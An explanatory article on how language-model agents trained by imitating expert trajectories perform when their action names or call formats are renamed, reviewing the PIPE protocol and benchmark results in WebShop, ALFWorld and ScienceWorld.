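# How language-model agents trained by imitation respond to renamed actions and changed action formats

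## Agents trained on expert trajectories and the interface they learn from

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task step by step, for example in a web shop, a database or a simulated house. The model only produces text, which other software turns into actions, so it has to write each action in an agreed form, with a particular name followed by arguments in a particular notation. The action names, their descriptions and the call format make up the *interface*.

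Developers often build language-model agents by recording a capable agent at work and training a second, usually smaller model to imitate it. The general method, *behavioural cloning*, is supervised learning on the actions an expert took in recorded situations. *Trajectory fine-tuning* (trajectory-SFT) is behavioural cloning of a language model on whole recorded interactions, or trajectories. The recordings typically use one set of action names and one format. If someone later renames the actions but doesn't change the task, some of these agents fail most of the tasks they used to complete and keep writing the old names. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested across 16 environments whether such agents had learned what the actions do or only what they are called.

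### The agent loop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) built a simulated shopping site from 1.18 million Amazon products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. One instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for less than 50 dollars. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave a language model this purchase as a worked example, and *ArCHer* (2024) reprints the example.

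Before the first action, the software gives the model a prompt that describes the environment, states the task and lists the actions. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) prints the WebShop prompt in full. It lists two actions, `search[keywords]` and `click[value]`, and says that the value must be one of the buttons currently available.

The agent begins with `search[3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin]`. A parser, a small piece of ordinary code, splits this string into a name and an argument, matches `search` to an action the site accepts, and runs the query. The site returns a page of results as text, called the *observation*. The software adds the call and the observation to the record, and the model writes its next call with the whole record as input.

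That call is `click[B078GWRC1J]`, where the text in brackets is the product code of a matching deodorant. The new page offers several scents and sizes. *ReSpAct* (2024), which uses the same listing, gives the price as $10.99. The agent then calls `click[bright citrus]`, `click[3 ounce (pack of 1)]` and `click[Buy Now]` to complete the purchase. Between calls, it also writes short "thoughts", such as a note that the item comes in the right scent and size. These thoughts change nothing in the shop, but they stay in the record and can guide later calls.

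Gu and colleagues write one round of this loop as

$$\hat{A}_t \sim \pi_\theta(P_{\mathcal{E}}, P_{\mathcal{T}}, \mathcal{I}, O_{\le t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $P_{\mathcal{E}}$ describes the environment, $P_{\mathcal{T}}$ states the task, $\mathcal{I}$ is the interface, and $O_{\le t}$ stands for the observations up to round $t$. The model's output $\hat{A}_t$ is text, and it becomes an action only if the parser accepts it.

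The effect of a wrong word depends on the parser. According to Zeng and colleagues' WebShop prompt, an invalid action does nothing. Under their prompt for a database task, a reply that matches none of the permitted patterns immediately fails the whole run. While collecting training data, they instead replaced a badly formatted output with the valid action whose text it most resembled. Even an invalid call that does no direct harm uses up one of a limited number of rounds. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) allows 10 rounds in WebShop, which leaves room for only five wasted calls in the deodorant purchase.

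The score, by contrast, takes no account of what the actions are called. In *WebShop*, Yao and colleagues compute the reward for a purchase as

$$r = k \cdot \frac{m' + n' + p}{m + n + 1}$$

The fraction is the share of the customer's requirements that the purchase meets. The customer asks for $m$ attributes and $n$ options, the purchase matches $m'$ and $n'$ of them, and $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. The factor $k$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. Suppose the deodorant request counts as one attribute (suitable for sensitive skin), two options (scent and size) and a price. An agent that does not select the size then gets 3/4. The calculation does not use the word `click`. The original paper writes the action as `choose[...]`, and later prompts changed it to `click[...]`.

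### What behavioural cloning rewards

Training starts from a set $D$ of recorded expert runs. Let $x$ be the prompt of a run, $c_t$ everything recorded before step $t$, and $y_{t,j}$ the $j$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of what the expert wrote at that step. Behavioural cloning looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_{t,j} \mid x, c_t, y_{t,<j})$$

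Xi and colleagues write the same objective as a maximisation, with separate terms for the expert's thoughts and actions. Observations are part of the history $c_t$, so the model learns to respond to web pages but not to generate them.

The objective rewards a model for giving high probability to exactly what the expert wrote next. It contains no term for whether the purchase succeeds. Suppose the expert wrote `click`, and that word is a single token. A model that gives it a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. A model that splits its probability evenly between `click` and `press` has a loss of 0.69, even if a shop would treat the two words alike. Training therefore pushes probability towards the recorded name, but it doesn't determine whether the model reads that name off the action list in the prompt or recalls it from earlier examples, since both give a low loss.

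### Where the trajectories come from

Developers usually train these agents by having a strong model perform tasks, keeping the runs that succeed, and training a weaker model on them. Zeng and colleagues used this method in October 2023 to make AgentInstruct, a dataset of 1,866 trajectories from six agent tasks. GPT-4 generated most of the runs, with one complete example in its prompt and a written thought before every action. For five of the six tasks, the researchers kept only runs with a perfect score. About one in nineteen of the 35,341 instructions yielded a trajectory for the dataset, though for WebShop the figure was 351 out of 1,485. Filtering seems to have helped. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered runs scored 1.96 on the tasks it had trained on, against 1.34 for one trained on unfiltered runs (both weighted averages of normalised task scores).

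The models trained on AgentInstruct, called AgentLM, have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and start from the chat versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model family of 2023. Agent trajectories had a sampling weight of 20 per cent in the training mixture, and ordinary conversations made up the rest. Scores on the training tasks rose greatly, with the smallest model going from 4.4 to 63.6 on WebShop and from 2 to 84 on ALFWorld, a household simulation. GPT-4, which generated most of the trajectories, scored 58.6 and 78.

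Zeng and colleagues also found far fewer elementary mistakes after training, such as invalid actions and endless repetition. They took this to mean that training had activated abilities Llama 2 already had, rather than merely overfitting it to the tasks. That may be right, but learning the required names and format would probably also reduce invalid actions.

In June 2024, Xi and colleagues released AgentGym, a larger collection that puts 14 environments into a uniform format. It includes two sets of expert trajectories, AgentTraj with 6,130 and AgentTraj-L with 14,485. Besides language models, the experts included people, who produced 500 of the 3,930 WebShop runs in AgentTraj-L. The ScienceWorld runs follow solutions supplied with the simulator, to which GPT-4-Turbo added thoughts. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model completed 0.5 per cent of WebShop tasks before training on AgentTraj-L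 and 73.5 per cent afterwards.

Four environments come up repeatedly in the experiments on renaming:

- **WebShop** is the shopping site described above. The agent has to find a product, choose its options and buy it.
- **ALFWorld** is a household described in text. The agent moves between rooms and furniture and handles objects, for instance to put a pan on the dining table, with commands such as `go to`, `take` and `open`.
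- **ScienceWorld** is a text simulation of elementary-school science, with 30 types of task that include using measuring instruments and running simple experiments. Its runs are long, at about 20 rounds on average in AgentTraj-L.
- **The AgentBench database task** comes from AgentBench, a 2023 collection of agent tests. The agent answers questions about a MySQL database, or changes its contents, by writing queries in SQL. It marks each reply as either an `Operation` to run or an `Answer` to submit.

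The environments differ considerably in the number of action names to learn and the number of examples to learn them from. The action-name counts below come from Gu and colleagues, who used the AgentGym versions of the first three environments.

| Environment | Action names | Runs in AgentInstruct | Runs in AgentTraj-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 2 | 351 | 3,930 |
| ALFWorld | 13 | 336 | 2,420 |
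| ScienceWorld | 26 | none | 2,120 |
| AgentBench database | 2 | 538 | none |

### Compounding errors and changed names

An agent trained by imitation can fail in conditions absent from its training data. In the classical case, called *compounding error*, the agent's own mistakes create those conditions. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1990 while training a neural network to steer a vehicle from a human driver's example. A good driver seldom drifts out of the lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to return to it.

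Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the problem a mathematical form in 2010. Suppose a cloned agent errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visited. In the worst case it never recovers from an error, and every step from that point on is lost. The expected number of lost steps in a run of length $T$ is then at most

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

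which grows with the square of the run's length. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the bound is 0.3 steps for a five-step purchase and 9.3 for a thirty-step household task. In WebShop, a compounding error might start with a click on the wrong deodorant. The agent lands on a page the expert never opened, and perhaps no recorded run shows how to go back. Keeping only successful runs probably makes this worse, because it throws out many of the runs in which something went wrong.

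Suppose instead that only the interface changes, which is $\mathcal{I}$ in the notation above. The site now accepts `find` and `press` in place of `search` and `click`, and the prompt lists the new names. The deodorant still costs $10.99, the same buttons lead to the same pages, and the expert's route remains correct once each call is renamed. The agent can fail on its first call, without any earlier mistake, because the unfamiliar names are already in the prompt.

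A change of interface can cause compounding error. An agent that writes `click[...]` in the renamed shop gets an error message instead of a product page. If the training runs contain few such messages, the agent is now also in a situation its expert rarely faced.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a change of names

A benchmark normally tests a trained agent on tasks that were not in its training data. For WebShop, these are new shopping instructions. The rest of the prompt, including the action list, stays the same because the software that recorded the trajectories also runs the test. Gu and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore raise its score by exploiting regularities of the interface, and that this score will look the same as one earned by understanding the actions. When they renamed WebShop's two actions, AgentLM-13B's score fell from 61.2 to below 5.

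Zeng and colleagues ran the usual check for leaked test data, looking for stretches of ten tokens that appeared in both their training and test examples. In WebShop, 47 per cent of the test tokens fell within such a stretch, mainly because the instructions use stock phrases about price, but only one of the 200 test examples overlapped enough to cause concern. This is decent evidence that the model had not memorised the test tasks, but it does not show whether the model relies on the interface, which training and test share by design.

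Researchers also test agents in environments absent from training. Results on these *held-out* tests are often much worse than on *held-in* tests, which use the training environments. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Agent-FLAN, a recipe that succeeded AgentTuning and includes ALFWorld in its data. The model completed 67.2 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 22.4 per cent for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. On ScienceWorld, which was held out, it completed 1.1 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for Meta's version.

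Zeng and colleagues also found that the trajectories added little to their smaller models' performance on held-out tasks. The 7-billion-parameter AgentLM scored 0.67, compared with 0.64 for a version trained on the ordinary conversations alone. At 70 billion parameters, adding the trajectories raised the score from 0.98 to 1.40.

Held-out tests show that something fails to transfer, but they are poor at identifying what. Moving from ALFWorld to ScienceWorld changes the goals, objects, required knowledge and action names at once. An agent may fail in ScienceWorld because it knows too little about measuring instruments, or because it keeps using ALFWorld commands. Distinguishing these causes requires keeping the task fixed and changing only the action names.

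## When a renamed action leaves the task unchanged

A renaming leaves the task unchanged if it alters only the strings the agent has to write. The tasks, the effects and descriptions of the actions, the observations and the scoring all stay the same. If the shop's `click` action is renamed `press`, then `press[Buy Now]` must do exactly what `click[Buy Now]` did, and the prompt must explain `press` in the same words it used for `click`.

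To put this formally, let $\sigma$ be a rule that gives every original name a new name and never gives two actions the same one. For a call $a$, $\sigma(a)$ is the same call with its name replaced and its arguments left alone. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the original environment, $\mathcal{E}'$ the renamed one, and $r$ the score. The renaming preserves the task if every sequence of calls $a_1, \dots, a_T$ satisfies

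$$r_{\mathcal{E}'}(\sigma(a_1), \dots, \sigma(a_T)) = r_{\mathcal{E}}(a_1, \dots, a_T)$$

and produces the same observations in both environments. Every successful route through the original environment then has an equally short counterpart in the renamed one, so the best possible score does not change.

Even if renaming an action leaves the task unchanged, a particular model may not find both versions equally easy. Renaming tests depend on the assumption that it does. If the new names are inherently harder to use, a lower score is weak evidence about what the agent learned in training.

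*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) uses a wider definition. It calls a change semantics-preserving if the tool that solves the task is still available and still solves it, even if its position in the list or the other tools have changed. This definition includes changes that alter the decision itself. In some of the paper's tests, the list contains two tools with the same description but different prices. The more expensive tool keeps the familiar name, the cheaper one gets a new name, and the user asks for the cheaper option. With changes of this kind, some of which concern speed instead of price, the accuracy of an untrained Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters drops from 63.7 to 24.2 per cent. The model faces a new choice as well as a new name, so isolating the effect of the name requires the narrower definition.

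### The PIPE protocol

Gu and colleagues call their test PIPE, short for Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. It consists of a wrapper, a thin layer of code between the agent and an existing environment. The environment itself keeps running on the original names. In the deodorant purchase, the wrapper works as follows:

1. Before the first round, it replaces the original names in the prompt. The agent reads that it may use `find[keywords]` and `press[value]`.
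2. The agent writes `find[3 ounce bright citrus deodorant sensitive skin]`. The wrapper turns `find` back into `search` and passes the call on, and the shop runs the query as usual.
3. The shop returns a page of results. The wrapper replaces any original action names in that text and shows it to the agent.
4. If the agent now writes `click[B078GWRC1J]`, the wrapper blocks the call, although the shop would have understood it, and returns an error. In the runs that Gu and colleagues print, the error even supplies the right word: "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead."

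The wrapper must block the old names, because otherwise an agent that had memorised `click` would score as well as before and the test would not detect the memorisation. The error message technically breaks the rule that observations stay the same, but only agents that use an old name see it.

Each agent takes the test with the original action names, with synonyms, and with meaningless symbols. The *rename gap* is the score after renaming minus the score before, in points, so a negative gap means the score fell. Gu and colleagues usually report the average of the synonym gap and the symbol gap, which can hide a large difference between the two. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini in the AgentBench version of WebShop, the average is −18.5, but the gap is −2.0 with synonyms and about −35 with symbols.

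The wrapper does not always keep the descriptions intact. TextCraft, one of the AgentGym environments, is a text game about crafting items in Minecraft. In the original prompt, the agent can "get an object (ingredients) from the inventory or the environment". After symbol renaming, it can "z1 an object (ingredients) from the z2 or the environment". The word `get` both named the action and explained it, and the wrapper replaced both uses. Gu and colleagues write that a detailed description of each function survives the renaming, but here the agent has to work out from the rest of the sentence that `z1` means fetching something. Strong models do this without trouble. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 95 before the renaming and 94 after. Google's untrained Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters fell from 42 to 24.

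Tajdini and colleagues change a tool's name separately from its description. In one of their examples, they rename `religion.get_origin` to `function_02` but leave unchanged the sentence explaining that the tool retrieves the origin and founder of a religion.

### Kinds of renaming

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several more kinds of renaming in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* Together with the tests described above, that makes six kinds. Their agents answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools that look up details such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices in an anonymised database.

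| Kind | Example | Effect on the task | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym renaming | `click` → `press` | None, if the synonym is a good one | Gu and colleagues, Lv and colleagues |
| Symbol renaming | `click` → `z2` | None, but the name no longer helps | Gu and colleagues |
| Added noise words | `search_map_coordinates` → `search_for_map_coordinates` | None | Lv and colleagues |
| Random identifiers | `search_map_coordinates` → `Tool_c3d8` | None, but the name no longer helps | Lv and colleagues |
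| Swapped names | The search action gets a name that suggests clicking, and the click action one that suggests searching | None, but the names contradict what the actions do | Tajdini and colleagues |
| Familiar name, old use forbidden | `get_adult_cost_by_name` now calculates only a service fee | Changed | Lv and colleagues |

Replacing action names with random identifiers is a kind of symbol renaming. Some PIPE mappings also replace labels in the output format. For example, one changes `ACTION` to `MOVE` in the AgentBench version of ALFWorld. These label replacements are better treated as format changes.

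Swapping action names leaves the task formally unchanged, since the correct sequence of calls still earns the same score. But the agent can then succeed only by ignoring what the names suggest. Tajdini and colleagues found that swapping reduced a WebShop agent's score to zero, but that alone doesn't show that the agent had memorised its training names. An agent that had never seen the shop might also assume that a button called "search" searches, as it does in most software.

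A test does not meet the definition if it forbids the old use of a familiar name. In the test by Lv and colleagues, the description of `get_adult_cost_by_name` changes, and a new tool called `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` takes over the calculation of ticket prices. An agent that still uses the old name to calculate a ticket price makes a valid call to the wrong tool, so it gets no error for using an unknown name. Lv and colleagues call this "semantic conflict" and distinguish it from the "surface drift" of ordinary renaming. Conflict tests can show whether an agent follows a tool's name over its description, but their results are not comparable with a rename gap.

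### Whether new names make the task harder

Gu and colleagues had several reviewers who knew tool-using agents check each proposed synonym independently. The reviewers asked whether it expressed the same intent as the original name, whether it made the action easier or harder to understand, and whether it fitted the other names in the environment. The test used only the synonyms they agreed on.

The better evidence comes from *untrained agents*, meaning models not fine-tuned on the trajectories in question, whatever other training they have had. Gu and colleagues ran three such models in six AgentBench environments and seven such models in ten AgentGym environments. The rename gap, averaged over all model-environment pairs in each benchmark, is −1.0 points on AgentBench and −1.1 on AgentGym.

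Other tests had similar results. When Tajdini and colleagues replaced all tool and argument names with neutral identifiers in 2,501 function-calling questions, the accuracy of two untrained Qwen models fell from 63.7 to 61.5 per cent and from 84.2 to 82.0 per cent. Lv and colleagues renamed three tools, one at a time. Their untrained model answered 29.3 per cent of questions correctly with the original names, and averaged 29.3 per cent with noise words and 27.2 per cent with synonyms.

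Still, some of the synonyms are odd. In ALFWorld, `open` becomes `unseal`, a word people don't normally use for opening a fridge. In ScienceWorld, `pour` becomes `decant`, `read` becomes `peruse`, and `flush`, which is used for toilets, becomes `rinse`. `unseal` seems to have done little harm, since the seven untrained models averaged 32.9 in ALFWorld with the original names and 34.6 with the synonyms.

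Lv and colleagues replaced `search_map_coordinates` with `lookup_location_latlong`, which suggests that latitude comes first, although the tool returns longitude first. With the new name, the untrained model's accuracy fell by about five points, and its share of invalid calls more than doubled to 18.2 per cent. The misleading order might have contributed, but it would not by itself explain calls to a tool that doesn't exist.

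Symbols may also be hard for the agent to keep track of. In ScienceWorld it must remember what `z1` to `z26` stand for over runs of about 20 rounds, and some pairs are easy to confuse (`z10` starts a device and `z8` stops it). Before Gu and colleagues trained them, the four open models lost 4.3 to 9.3 points there with symbols and 2.9 to 6.5 with synonyms, so the symbols themselves probably account for only part of the loss.

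The loss of accuracy also varies greatly from model to model. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) includes a small test that renames 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` and keeps their descriptions and parameters the same. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters. It fell from 100 to 80 per cent for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 of the same size, and from 73 to 47 per cent for the Gemma version without instruction tuning. None of these models was fine-tuned on trajectories for the test, so that kind of fine-tuning can't explain the loss here.

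The most awkward case is GPT-5-mini in WebShop. The table gives its scores and those of some other untrained agents in the two versions of the shop that Gu and colleagues used.

| Version of WebShop | Untrained agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| AgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| AgentBench | GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |
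| AgentGym | GPT-5-mini | 21.9 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| AgentGym | Gemma 3 4B | 28.3 | 11.6 | 16.1 |
| AgentGym | Qwen3 14B | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

In the AgentBench version of WebShop, GPT-5-mini lost nearly all of its score when `search` and `click` were renamed `z1` and `z2`. The new names were still usable, since there were only two to remember and the older GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher with them than with the originals. The cause of the drop is unclear. GPT-5-mini may already have been trained on WebShop data, since the benchmark has been public since 2022 and "untrained" means only that the model wasn't trained on the trajectories used in these experiments.

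In the AgentGym version, GPT-5-mini lost about two thirds of its score after the renaming, yet Gu and colleagues recorded an average of 0.00 calls per task to the names that the shop no longer accepted. This counts against the explanation that the agent was simply attached to the old names, since an agent can evidently do much worse after a renaming without calling them. If GPT-5-mini had been fine-tuned on trajectories, its scores would have looked like clear evidence that it had learned names instead of meanings.

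The assumption that renaming actions adds no difficulty holds fairly well on average across many models and environments. It may not hold for a particular model in a particular environment, and the results of tests on trained agents often depend on such cases.

### How the choice of meaningless label matters

An experiment by Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *LOMEKWI*, illustrates that a meaningless label can be hard to use for more than one reason. Lomekwi is a text game in which the agent must open a set of locked doors within a limited number of actions. The agent can search the doors for keys one by one, or combine two of the fragments it finds into a machine that produces keys. The researchers gave the doors, keys, fragments and machine new labels in every episode to stop the model from drawing on its knowledge of other games.

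They compared three sources of labels, using Anthropic's Claude Opus and the same 40 game worlds each time:

- **Word-like nonsense**, such as `mifkand` and `varmkey`. The model solved 24 of the 40 episodes, but it often treated the labels as names from a fantasy game. In one episode it made up a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", followed by a "rune-sphere" that resets the vault. Neither exists in Lomekwi.
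- **Random strings**, such as `5GOSZE6r`. The model solved none. It lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that did not exist.
- **Single letters**, such as `k` and `x`. The model solved 26 episodes, without invented stories or tracking errors.

With 40 episodes per scheme, the difference between 24 and 26 is too small to be meaningful, although the transcripts differed clearly. The difference between 26 and 0 is large enough to be meaningful. The only change to the game was how easily the model could copy and remember a label.

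Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues relabelled objects but not verbs such as `examine` and `combine`, so their result doesn't carry over directly to renamed actions. Agents also usually have their list of actions in the prompt, whereas new objects appear during play in Lomekwi. But the same two dangers plausibly apply to renamed actions. The symbols in PIPE, such as `z1`, are reassuringly closer to single letters than to random strings. The random identifiers used by Lv and colleagues, such as `Tool_c3d8`, have only four random characters after a readable prefix, compared with eight in `5GOSZE6r`, but some of the errors they cause could still be copying errors. A researcher who tries only one kind of label cannot tell whether an agent depends on the old names or struggles with the new ones.

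### What an untrained control has to provide

Every renaming test therefore needs an untrained agent that faces the same new names in the same environment. The best choice is the very model from which training started. The quantity of interest is then the difference between the two rename gaps:

$$\left(S'_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{trained}}\right) - \left(S'_{\text{untrained}} - S_{\text{untrained}}\right)$$

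where $S$ is the score with the original names and $S'$ the score after renaming.

Gu and colleagues provide this control in the AgentGym half of their study, where they tested four open models before and after fine-tuning them. In the AgentBench half, they compared the AgentLM models with OpenAI's models, which differ from AgentLM in much more than trajectory fine-tuning. The Llama 2 chat models from which AgentLM started would have been the natural control, but they would not have helped much. Zeng and colleagues report that the smallest of them scored only 4.4 on WebShop, so its score could hardly fall further.

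The same problem affects some of the controls that Gu and colleagues did run. Qwen3 14B looks completely robust in the AgentGym version of WebShop, scoring 9.6 with the original names and 9.4 and 9.7 after renaming, but it was already failing at most of the task with the original names. The two highest-scoring of the seven untrained agents in that environment, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5-mini, each lost more than half of their score on average.

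Gemma 3 4B also shows why the untrained scores are needed to interpret the rename gap. Its average gap in this shop was −23.0 points after trajectory fine-tuning, but it was already −14.5 before, so training might explain only 8.5 points. As a share of the score with the original action names, the loss fell from 51 per cent before training to 27 per cent after it.

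## How far scores fall when actions are renamed

ALFWorld agents walk to furniture with the command `go to`. In January 2025, Fu and colleagues changed it to `move to` and tested two agents that had trained on ALFWorld trajectories. Their success rates fell by 12.7 and 15.8 points. A year later, Gu and colleagues ran renaming tests in 16 environments, where some trained agents lost nearly their whole score and others lost nothing. Because the results vary so much between agents and environments, the individual figures are more informative than any average.

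### Reworded commands in ALFWorld

Fu and colleagues compared four Llama 3 agents, each with 8 billion parameters, on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Two had trained on data that included ALFWorld, one on AgentGym's trajectories and the other with the Agent-FLAN recipe. The third, AgentRefine, had trained on invented environments and had no ALFWorld data. The fourth was Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3, without further agent training. The researchers reworded the commands in four ways and adjusted the simulator to match. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

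| Change to the commands | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | Untrained Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| `clean`, `cool` and `heat` take `using` instead of `with` | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 23.1 |
| `go to` → `move to` | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 24.6 |
| `take X from Y` → `from Y take X` | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 17.9 |
| `drawer 1` → `drawer1` | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 17.9 |

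Only the change from `go to` to `move to` renames an action. The others change the call format by altering a preposition, the word order or the spacing, and most of them lowered scores more. Changing `with` to `using` lowered Agent-FLAN's score by 45.6 points, although only tasks that involve cleaning, cooling or heating need the affected commands. Its progress rate, which includes intermediate goals, fell much less, from 79.7 to 58.8. The agent probably still found the right objects in many runs but then failed to clean, cool or heat them.

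Fu and colleagues report an average loss of 25.6 points for the AgentGym agent and 30.4 for Agent-FLAN. These averages include the score with the original commands, which makes the loss look smaller. They also include a fifth condition that isn't a rewording, in which the researchers removed the test environments from the training data and retrained both agents. The agents then completed only 5.9 and 1.5 per cent of the tasks, which makes the loss look larger. These two effects nearly cancel out, since the four rewordings alone give average losses of 24.4 and 29.0 points. But the loss from renaming an action is only about half of the reported average.

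That smaller loss is still unlikely to be due to chance. When Fu and colleagues ran each agent ten times with random sampling, the standard deviation of the success rate was 3.3 points for the AgentGym agent and 3.9 for Agent-FLAN. The untrained Llama 3 and AgentRefine both did slightly better with `move to` than with `go to`, so the new name does not seem harder to use.

The change in spacing is a less reliable test of memorisation. Fu and colleagues also trained a version of AgentRefine on only 4,000 examples, and its success rate fell from 36.6 to 13.4 per cent when the spaces were removed. The AgentGym agent lost almost exactly as much, but this version of AgentRefine had never trained on ALFWorld, so it could not have memorised how ALFWorld writes `drawer 1`. With `move to` instead of `go to`, it scored 37.3 per cent, about the same as before.

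*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same rules a month later. Its success rates for the AgentGym, Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine agents match the earlier ones to the decimal under every rule, so they are not an independent replication. The paper also adds a new agent, in which an untrained Llama 3 model attempts each task five times and a separate reward model, which Xia and colleagues trained to judge runs, picks the best attempt. This agent completed 54.5 per cent of the tasks with `go to` and 53.0 per cent with `move to`. The reward model had trained on ALFWorld runs, so such training does not always make an agent fragile. However, the reward model only ranks attempts and never has to write a command.

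### AgentLM in the renamed web shop

Gu and colleagues found the largest losses in the AgentBench version of WebShop, where they renamed `search` and `click` to `query` and `select` in one test and to `z1` and `z2` in another. AgentLM-13B's score fell from 61.2 to 4.44 with the synonyms and to 3.08 with the symbols, so the agent hardly ever bought a suitable product.

The table compares WebShop with two other AgentBench environments. In the knowledge-graph task, the agent answers questions by calling seven functions, such as `get_relations`, on a large database of facts. In the operating-system task, it works in a Linux terminal and marks each step as `bash`, `answer` or `finish`. Each cell lists the score with the original names, then with synonyms, then with symbols.

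| Agent | WebShop | Knowledge graph | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 → 1.3 / 2.4 | 22.3 → 14.5 / 16.8 | 9.0 → 6.3 / 4.2 |
| AgentLM-13B | 61.2 → 4.4 / 3.1 | 28.0 → 25.0 / 21.4 | 14.6 → 7.0 / 6.9 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 → 2.3 / 0 | 35.4 → 25.0 / 28.3 | 22.2 → 13.9 / 21.5 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 → 13.6 / 0 | 2.5 → 0 / 2.5 | 6.3 → 9.7 / 6.9 |

Larger agents were not more robust to renamed actions. AgentLM-70B lost 98 per cent of its WebShop score on average, compared with 94 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the knowledge-graph task, AgentLM-70B also had the largest average loss of the three AgentLM models, at 8.8 points.

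Outside WebShop, the losses are much smaller. In the knowledge-graph task, the AgentLM models lost between 4.8 and 8.8 points on average, while the three untrained OpenAI models ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 11.3. This difference is in the same direction as in WebShop, but far smaller. In the operating-system task, AgentLM-13B lost half its score, but that was only about 11 of 144 tasks. In Mind2Web, where the agent chooses operations on real web pages, no AgentLM model lost more than 5 points on average. The two remaining AgentBench environments, ALFWorld and the database task, rename labels in the reply format instead of actions.

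Tajdini and colleagues confirmed the WebShop collapse in October 2026. When they renamed `search` and `click` to `find` and `press`, the score of the released AgentLM-7B fell from 78.9 to 5.5. Gu and colleagues had used different synonyms and a different set-up, in which the same model scored 55.2 before the renaming. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory's software or one choice of synonyms.

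The size of the fall may depend on the kind of name, however. When Tajdini and colleagues gave the two actions neutral identifiers in the style of `function_01`, the same released model still scored 75.7. In their shop, renaming lowered the score by 73.4 points with synonyms but by only 3.2 with neutral identifiers. The result with neutral identifiers is hard to reconcile with the score of 2.4 that Gu and colleagues measured with `z1` and `z2`, which are also meaningless labels. The cause of the difference isn't clear, but AgentLM-7B can evidently shop under unfamiliar names in at least one set-up.

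### Agents trained on AgentGym trajectories

For the other ten environments, Gu and colleagues trained their own agents by fine-tuning Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion on AgentTraj-L. They updated all parameters in a single pass through the data. The table shows results for the three environments with the clearest gains from training or losses from renaming. Scores for WebShop and ScienceWorld include partial credit, while ALFWorld scores count completed tasks.

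| Environment | Model | Untrained, original names | Trained, original names | Trained, synonyms | Trained, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 4B | 7.5 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 12B | 22.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 8B | 46.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 14B | 50.5 | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Gemma 3 4B | 48.3 | 82.2 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
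| ScienceWorld | Gemma 3 12B | 38.7 | 84.7 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3 8B | 60.1 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen3 14B | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 |
| WebShop | Gemma 3 4B | 28.3 | 85.8 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| WebShop | Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 86.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3 8B | 10.8 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
| WebShop | Qwen3 14B | 9.6 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

Scores fell most in ScienceWorld, which has the most action names. Each trained model lost between 21 and 31 points there on average. In ALFWorld the trained models lost between 14 and 24 points. In WebShop both Qwen3 models scored above 80 under either kind of renaming, which is very different from the AgentLM result.

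Agents usually score lower when actions are renamed to meaningless symbols than when they are renamed to synonyms. In ALFWorld, the trained Gemma 3 12B completed 31.5 per cent of tasks with synonyms and 13 per cent with symbols. In WebShop, however, the trained Gemma 3 4B scored 75.0 with symbols and 50.6 with synonyms.

Over all ten environments and four models, the average rename gap is −8.1 points after training and −1.9 before it. Most of this difference comes from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where the average gap is −22.6 after training and −2.7 before. Without these two and WebShop, the average gap in the remaining seven environments is −3.6 after training and −1.4 before, which is a small effect given how few tasks some of those environments have.

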